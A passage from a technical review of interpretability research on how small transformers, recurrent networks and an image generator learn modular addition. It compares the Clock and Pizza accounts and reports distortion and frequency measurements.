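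A prime modulus has no such cosets, so McCracken and colleagues replace them with residues that lie close together on one frequency's circle. For an answer of 7 at frequency 14, the nearby residues include 112, 7 and 15, which are 8 apart after wrapping. Another frequency gives high scores to a different group around 7, and the overlap between the groups identifies the answer. The analogy is loose because a remainder modulo 7 leaves several candidates exactly tied, whereas a single frequency gives the right answer the highest score when P is prime.

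To test the description, they replaced neurons with fitted sine waves in networks of one to four layers, using ten networks for each combination of learning rate and weight decay. In networks without attention, waves in a and b alone were enough to keep 100% accuracy across much of the range of learning rates and weight decays. In transformers, this held only for the first layer. Later layers also needed waves in a+b, which suggests that deeper transformers form the sum before the last layer.

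In about a quarter of the runs with modulus 91, some neurons were exceptions that combined several related frequencies, such as the multiples of 7. In one network examined closely, these neurons came in two groups of four, and deleting a whole group had little effect on accuracy.

The description covers both Clock and Pizza networks because it leaves out how they compute the sum angle. It is more general than the Fourier algorithm as Nanda and colleagues state it, since a network can fit the description without forming products as the mainline network does.

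### A recurrent network

*Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (Rangamani, 2025) reports the same waves in a network that has no attention and reads its input one token at a time. The network keeps a state of 256 numbers and updates it after a, b and the equals sign, using the same weights each time. The task was addition modulo 113 with 30% of the pairs in training, as in the mainline experiment. Test loss reached zero after about 4,000 of the 20,000 epochs.

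The embedding, the states and the output weights all use frequencies 6, 15, 20, 29, 47 and 54. Rangamani split the output matrix into ranked components with a singular value decomposition and found that the network needs only 12 of them. These form six pairs, each dominated by one frequency. This matches the mainline network's W_L, which has two directions per frequency.

He then projected the final state onto these directions and fitted a combination of cos(w_k(a+b)) and sin(w_k(a+b)) to each frequency. The relative errors ranged from 0.3% to 1.7%. Removing any one frequency from the output weights left accuracy at 99.4% or higher, but removing them one after another gave:

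| Frequencies removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 47 | 100% |
| 47, 29 | 100% |
| 47, 29, 54 | 87.3% |
| 47, 29, 54, 6 | 28.3% |
| 47, 29, 54, 6, 15 | 6.2% |
| All six | 0.885% |

The last figure is chance. Other runs with more training data, up to 70% of the pairs, had six to eight frequencies and the same paired structure.

These results establish three parts of the algorithm in the recurrent network: the circles in the embedding, the sum angles in the final state, and an output that depends on them. The analysis doesn't show how the state updates turn separate waves in a and b into waves in a+b, although Rangamani calls it a complete description.

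The explanation for ReLU does not carry over directly because this network uses tanh, an S-shaped function that changes sign with its input. On its own, such a function can't produce the second harmonic that doubles an angle, for the same reason that x and x³ failed when He and colleagues substituted them for ReLU. Adding a constant to the input breaks the symmetry, and a bias or the equals sign could supply that constant. The matrix that carries the state forward needs 32 components rather than 12, so it probably does more than preserve the original waves and would be a sensible place to look for the missing step.

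### Image generation and variable lookup

In the image generator that adds letters modulo 23, attention forms products of waves in the two inputs. Kim and colleagues also tested whether these products combine into sum angles. They trained the network on 90% of the pairs and kept each pair and its reverse in the same split, so the network could not answer a test question by recalling the reversed pair from training.

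The model outputs pixels, so it has no unembedding matrix to provide directions for each answer. Kim and colleagues instead placed the correct output picture in the result position, recorded the internal activity, and estimated sine and cosine directions from it. They then ran the model normally and projected the inputs of its MLP neurons onto these directions. The projections matched the angle-addition identities, including the signs that distinguish a sum from a difference.

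In this version of the task, which has one fixed picture per letter, there is evidence for the input waves, their products and the sum angles. That evidence is somewhat less independent than the mainline result, because the directions come from activity recorded with the correct answer already in place, whereas W_L contains no information about particular questions. The analysis also stops before the model turns the sum angle into a picture, so it doesn't show a step equivalent to scoring the candidates.

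Kim and colleagues then trained a model on 256 different pictures of each letter. This model starts from noise and refines the image over many steps. Early on, a few frequencies account for most of the variation in its internal activity, and this concentration fades later as the model works on the letter's appearance. To find when the arithmetic ends, the researchers gave the model a wrong answer mixed with different amounts of noise and checked whether it could still correct the answer. The point at which correction failed closely followed the point estimated from the frequencies (R² = 0.84). This links the periodic activity to when the arithmetic happens, but doesn't show that the model carries out every step of the algorithm.

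The two-layer transformer in *Assign and Add* must look up the values of variables before adding them. Its second-layer MLP does the addition without relying on varying attention. Any correct method of addition would give the MLP the same near-perfect accuracy, so identifying the Fourier algorithm there also requires finding the sum angles in the neurons and the matching waves in the output weights.

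## How much of the network the account explains

A description of the mainline network can aim to reproduce its answers, to reproduce its logits, or to explain how each layer computes its output. The Fourier algorithm meets these three standards to different degrees:

| Standard | What the account achieves | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Same answers | All 12,769 questions | Nothing |
| Same logits | 95% of the variance, from five cosines | About 5% |
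| Workings of each layer | Formulas for the embedding, the attention patterns, 433 neurons and W_L | 79 neurons, and how the MLP forms its products |

Getting the answers right is weak evidence about the mechanism, because any correct method of addition does so, including a complete lookup table.

### The missing 5% of the logits

With the weights implied by the published projections, the five cosines together contribute a standard deviation of about 11 to the logits. The 5% of the variance they don't explain then has a standard deviation of about 2.6. The correct answer's logit typically leads by about 18, so errors of that size don't change the network's answers, but they do change its confidence.

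Fuentes and colleagues measured something similar on the network's published weights. They subtracted each question's average logit, which doesn't affect the softmax, then fitted each candidate's logits separately with the cosines and sines of the five sum angles. This looser fit explains 96.9% of the variance, and no weighted sum of these waves can explain the other 3.1%. If that remainder came entirely from the waves varying in size between questions, the standard deviation of their size would be about 18% of the average.

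### What remains inside the layers

The 79 neurons make up 15% of the MLP. Nanda and colleagues set the threshold at 85%, so a neuron at 84% counts as unexplained even though its formula is almost as good as that of a neuron that just passes. When Balcells deleted all 79, the loss rose sixfold, which is equivalent to reducing the right answer's lead on every question by about 1.8, or a tenth of the typical lead. The account has no formula for what these neurons contribute.

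The larger gap in the account is the product step. The harmonic expansion of ReLU provides a mechanism for this step, but researchers have tested it mainly on networks with constant attention or no attention. They disagree about whether networks with ordinary attention, like the mainline network, do something different.

### Clock networks and Pizza networks

Zhong and colleagues argue that small transformers learn at least two algorithms. A Clock network uses attention to multiply the waves of a by the waves of b. A Pizza network averages the two embedded points, and its MLP then recovers the sum angle. The average lies closer to the centre of the circle when the points are further apart, and the difference-angle factor |cos(w(a−b)/2)| gives its distance from the centre as a fraction of the radius.

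"The Clock and the Pizza" compares two one-layer transformers trained on addition modulo 59. One has standard attention, and the other always gives the two numbers equal weight. The paper uses two measures to distinguish the algorithms these networks learn.

Gradient symmetricity tests whether small changes to the two embeddings affect the logits in the same way. For a random choice of a, b and c, it compares the gradient of c's logit with respect to the embedding of a to the gradient with respect to the embedding of b. The score is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, averaged over 100 such choices. A pure Pizza network scores 1 because its logits depend only on the sum of the two embeddings. In an ideal Clock network, the gradients at one frequency point at the angles w(c−b) and w(c−a), so their similarity is cos(w(a−b)), which averages to zero.

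Distance irrelevance uses only the logit of the correct answer. It is the standard deviation of that logit among pairs with the same a−b, averaged over all differences and divided by the logit's standard deviation over all pairs. It is 0 if the difference fully determines the logit and close to 1 if the difference has little effect.

| Measure | Constant attention | Standard attention |
|---|---|---|
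| Gradient symmetricity | 99.37% | 33.36% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |

We learn little about training from the 99.37%, because constant attention adds the two embeddings before the network can do anything else with them. The 33.36% is more informative because it rules out a pure Pizza network, though it is also well above the zero of an ideal Clock. Distance irrelevance is undefined for an ideal Clock, which gives every right answer the same logit and so leaves no variation to divide by. The measure therefore describes what a real network's imperfections depend on. A value of 0.85 means that the difference between the two inputs accounts for at most 28% of the variance in the right answer's logit.

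Zhong and colleagues also reran the networks with only some of the circles in the embedding. With three circles, the standard network answered all questions correctly and the constant-attention network answered 91.4% correctly. When they kept only one circle in the constant-attention network, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in its logits, and the Clock formula explained about 75%.

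Zhong and colleagues varied attention continuously by mixing the learned attention weights with constant ones. As the learned share grew, one-layer networks of width 128 switched from the Pizza algorithm to the Clock algorithm. Wider networks needed a larger learned share to switch. They suggest that networks near the boundary may use the Clock for some circles and the Pizza for others.

Zhong and colleagues' map of the two algorithms covers only about 34% of their one-layer transformers, those whose four leading embedding components are almost perfect single waves. Some of the excluded networks had embeddings shaped like lines or more complicated curves. Others may have been ordinary Fourier networks whose circles the component analysis had mixed together.

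### The 81% check

The 81% limit mentioned earlier gives a direct test for the difference-angle factor in the mainline network's published projections. The limit's derivation assumes that a projected wave has the right angle on every question but its size r depends on a−b.

P is odd, so each combination of a+b and a−b modulo P occurs for exactly one pair (a, b). The size of the wave is therefore unrelated to its angle. The best fit by a wave of constant size uses the average of r, and it explains

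FVE = (average of r)² / (average of r²).

In a pure Pizza network, the factor r is |cos(w(a−b)/2)|. Its average is 2/π and the average of its square is ½, so the fraction of variance explained (FVE) is 8/π², or 81.1%. The exact value for P = 113 is the same to three digits. The ten values measured in the mainline network range from 93.2% to 98.2%, and the lowest value among the four other networks with the same settings is 92.7%. All of these are well above 81.1%, so none of these networks can have the full factor in its output unless something offsets it.

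The check does not rule out a partial Pizza factor. If part of each wave has a constant size and the rest follows the Pizza factor, the Pizza part could supply 56% of the average size at an FVE of 93.2%, and 28% even at 98.2%.

This check doesn't identify the mechanism either. The constant-attention networks in *Modular addition without black-boxes* use the Pizza method, but components at double the frequencies offset most of that method's factor in the logits. A network can therefore pass the check without multiplying anything in its attention layer.

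The result is also established only for networks trained like the mainline one. The averages for the networks trained with a dropout of 0.2 are all below 81%. Those networks might have the full factor, or their fits might be poor for another reason.

### The case that both kinds are the same

In *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* (2025; ICLR 2026), Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues reject the division into two algorithms. They argue that neurons receive equivalent inputs whether a network uses constant or standard attention.

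Their theorem concerns a group of neurons at one frequency, each of which receives

cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ)

before ReLU, with its own phases φ and ψ. If φ = ψ in every neuron, all the inputs are combinations of just two quantities, cos(wa) + cos(wb) and sin(wa) + sin(wb). Plotted for all pairs, these fill a disc, as in the Pizza algorithm. If the two phases are independent, the inputs need four quantities, cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb), and the points form a torus, the surface of a ring. The circle of the Clock algorithm, on which a point's position depends only on a+b, can't occur in either case because the formula contains no products.

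The theorem's conclusion follows almost directly from its assumption, so the argument depends on whether trained networks fit the assumption. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues offer several kinds of evidence:

- They downloaded two of Zhong and colleagues' own networks, one labelled Clock and one Pizza, and examined one group of neurons in each. In both, two principal components explain more than 99% of the variance in the neurons' inputs, and the points form a disc.

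- In hundreds of trained networks, they recorded which pair (a, b) activates each neuron most. With either kind of attention, these pairs lie mostly near the diagonal a = b, as equal phases predict. The maximum mean discrepancy, a distance between distributions that is zero when they are identical, is only 0.034 between the two kinds. It is 0.289 between networks without attention that add the two embeddings and networks that place them side by side.

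- They counted the holes in each layer's representation, which separates a disc from a circle or a torus. The first layer was mostly a disc with both kinds of attention, and later layers moved towards a circle.

This is good evidence that ordinary attention changes the neurons' inputs less than the Clock description suggests, but weaker evidence that the change is unimportant. Suppose an ideal Pizza neuron also receives a wave in a+b, with a phase that matches its output weight, and this wave makes up 1% of the variance of its input. ReLU passes about half of the wave's amplitude. Because the neuron's own angle doubling is so inefficient, this increases the average size of the useful part of its output by about a quarter. A plot in which two components explain 99% of the variance might not show a contribution of that size.

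Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues' own results also show a difference between the two kinds of network. They recomputed gradient symmetricity for every choice of a, b and c modulo 59 instead of a sample of 100. The two distributions of gradient symmetricity overlap, and some individual networks are impossible to classify, but the discrepancy between the distributions is 0.775, which the researchers label a very strong difference in their table. In an appendix, they describe a likely source of the difference. Some neurons in the standard-attention networks receive a wave in a+b as well as the two separate waves, which is why the researchers describe attention as a weak non-linearity.

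The dispute is partly about what the names refer to. Zhong and colleagues define the Pizza algorithm by the factor in the output and say the circuit behind it can vary. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues compare the neurons' inputs. A network can have Pizza-like inputs and Clock-like outputs, so both groups can be right about what they measured.

The mainline network's neurons should receive a disc at frequencies 14, 41 and 42, yet its logits are close to plain cosines at all five frequencies. Calling it a Clock network describes its output fairly well but seems to overstate how much of the multiplication takes place in attention.

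### Measuring distortion between the residues

Fuentes and colleagues took another approach to the product step in the mainline network, asking whether the network still behaves like complex multiplication when the two embedded points move continuously, including to positions that don't correspond to any residue.

For each key frequency, they built a function G(z, w) from the trained network:

1. Replace the embeddings of a and b with two points, z and w, on the plane of that frequency. Keep the position vectors and the "=" token.

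2. Run the network's own attention and MLP.

3. Read the neurons along the cosine and sine directions of W_L for the same frequency, and treat the two results as one complex number.

They then held w fixed, moved z by a small amount ξ in every direction, and recorded how the output moved. For a smooth function, the change is approximately

αξ + βξ̄,

where ξ̄ is the complex conjugate of ξ, its mirror image. The Beltrami coefficient is μ = β/α. Multiplying by a fixed number only rotates and scales, so it sends a small circle to another circle and has μ = 0. Otherwise the circle becomes an ellipse whose long axis is (1+|μ|)/(1−|μ|) times its short one when |μ| is below 1. At |μ| = 1 the ellipse collapses to a line. Above 1 the function reverses orientation, so going anticlockwise round the small circle traces the ellipse clockwise.

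They computed the medians on a 16 × 16 grid of angles for the two points and the reversals on a finer grid of 128 × 128:

| Frequency | Median size of μ | Median axis ratio | Points with reversed orientation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0.347 | 2.06 | 1.3% |
| 35 | 0.390 | 2.27 | 8.9% |
| 41 | 0.304 | 1.87 | 5.8% |
| 42 | 0.446 | 2.61 | 21.5% |
| 52 | 0.400 | 2.28 | 4.1% |

The network therefore stretches small circles into ellipses about twice as long as they are wide, and in some places it flips them over. The measurement depends little on the use of artificial inputs. When Fuentes and colleagues started from the full embeddings of 40 real pairs instead, the medians ranged from 0.308 to 0.453.

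### Why the distortion does not refute the algorithm

The network receives only 113 points on each circle. Training directly constrains its behavior at those points, but not between them or off the circle. Many functions agree on every actual input and differ elsewhere.

On the unit circle 1/z̄ equals z, so the function w/z̄ gives the same results as zw on every question. But it reverses orientation everywhere, because moving z outwards moves the result inwards. The function zw/|z| also matches zw on the circle, and it flattens every small circle into a line. A network that used either function in step 2 would add perfectly. A non-zero Beltrami coefficient shows that the network's function is not complex multiplication over the whole plane, but the Fourier algorithm does not require it to be.

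We should therefore not expect the distortion to predict how well the network answers. Fuentes and colleagues tested this at epoch 9,400, when the network answered 51% of its held-out questions correctly. Over 8,939 held-out pairs, they correlated the size of μ with the right answer's lead. The rank correlations ranged from −0.006 to −0.026, far short of the 0.20 they had set in advance as the minimum for a meaningful effect. They did not keep the original scripts, but their reconstructions reproduce the reported values. The test does not cover the finished network, where almost every lead is large.

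### Controls and training

Low distortion is partly a product of training. The median distortion over the five frequencies fell from 0.939 with the random starting weights to 0.390 at epoch 40,000. For comparison, a random function that is linear in each input separately has a median of exactly 1 and reverses orientation half the time. The fall was uneven across frequencies, with frequency 52 going only from 0.404 to 0.400.

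Fuentes and colleagues also compared the key frequencies with their 20 random planes of the embedding, scaled to the same size. The typical random plane had a median of 0.697, but three fell within the range of the key frequencies. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the random planes' elliptical shape may cause some of the extra distortion.

Most of the fall in distortion happened early. By epoch 2,400, four of the frequencies had completed between 75% and 97% of their total change (frequency 52 is excluded because it barely changed). The five sum angles still explained less than 3% of the variance in the logits at that point, so low distortion does not indicate that a network has learned to add.

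### What the distortion suggests about the product step

We can calculate the Beltrami coefficient μ of a pure Pizza network. The network's neurons receive only the sum s = z + w. With evenly spread phases and no bias, the output has the same length as s and twice its angle. Moving s outwards therefore moves the output outwards by the same distance, while moving s sideways moves the output sideways twice as far. The axis ratio is 2 everywhere, so |μ| is ⅓.

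The medians for frequencies 14 and 41 are close to these values, at 0.347 and 0.304. At frequency 14, every point with reversed orientation lies where z and w are opposite or nearly opposite, which is where the Pizza function fails because s is close to zero. The medians for frequencies 35, 42 and 52 are further from ⅓.

The attention heads may explain this split. Their patterns depend almost entirely on frequencies 35, 42 and 52, so moving z on the plane of frequency 14 or 41 hardly changes the attention weights. At those two frequencies, the network should act like one with constant attention.

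Fuentes and colleagues made another measurement that supports this. They compared neighbouring grid points at frequencies 14 and 42 and recorded whether the same neurons were active at both points. When they are, the MLP is linear between the points, so only a change in attention can alter μ. The typical change in μ between neighbours with the same active neurons was zero to four decimal places at frequency 14 and 0.026 at frequency 42. Attention therefore has some effect at frequency 42, although heads 1 and 3, the two heads with that pattern, should cancel. Their cancellation must be incomplete, which would also help to explain why their query and key weights survived weight decay.

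These results make it likely that the MLP forms its products at frequencies 14 and 41 by the Pizza method. However, on real questions, the projections at frequency 14 fit plain sum-angle waves at 93%, well above the 81% of a pure Pizza network. The better fit probably comes from the parts of the embedding that the experiment replaced or held fixed, but the measurements do not show which parts.

### Frequencies that appear in doubled pairs

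This correction may come from double frequencies, which Zhong and colleagues found in their constant-attention network before *Modular addition without black-boxes* reported them. Each of the network's three main circles had an "accompanying" circle at twice the frequency, which supplies the same correction. By the end of training, the accompanying circles were still visible in the embedding but did little. The main circles alone gave 99.7% accuracy, and the accompanying circles alone gave 16.7%.

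Frequency 31 in the mainline embedding fits this description, since it is equivalent to twice 41. Fuentes and colleagues' other training runs contain more cases. They trained six networks with the mainline settings and measured the five strongest embedding frequencies in each. Of the 30 medians, 22 lie between 0.30 and 0.45, but five are above 0.5. Four of those five belong to a frequency that is equivalent to twice another on the same network's list:

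| Run | Frequency | Median size of μ | Twice the frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35 | 0.908 | 39 |
| 3 | 18 | 0.990 | 9 |
| 5 | 37 | 0.712 | 38 |
| 6 | 43 | 1.748 | 35 |

In the mainline network, frequency 31 also has an unusually high median of 1.219. A likely reason is that Fuentes and colleagues chose the frequencies by their strength in the embedding, which does not guarantee that the network uses them in its output. An accompanying circle would pass this selection but give an odd result, because the experiment measures it at its own frequency rather than at the frequency it helps.

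The pattern has exceptions. In run 4, frequency 49 is equivalent to twice 32 but has an ordinary median of 0.364. In run 1, frequency 6 is twice frequency 3, but frequency 3 has the high median. Still, the six runs contain six doubled pairs, and about two would be expected if frequencies were chosen at random. Frequency 31 therefore looks less like an accident than it did from the mainline network alone.
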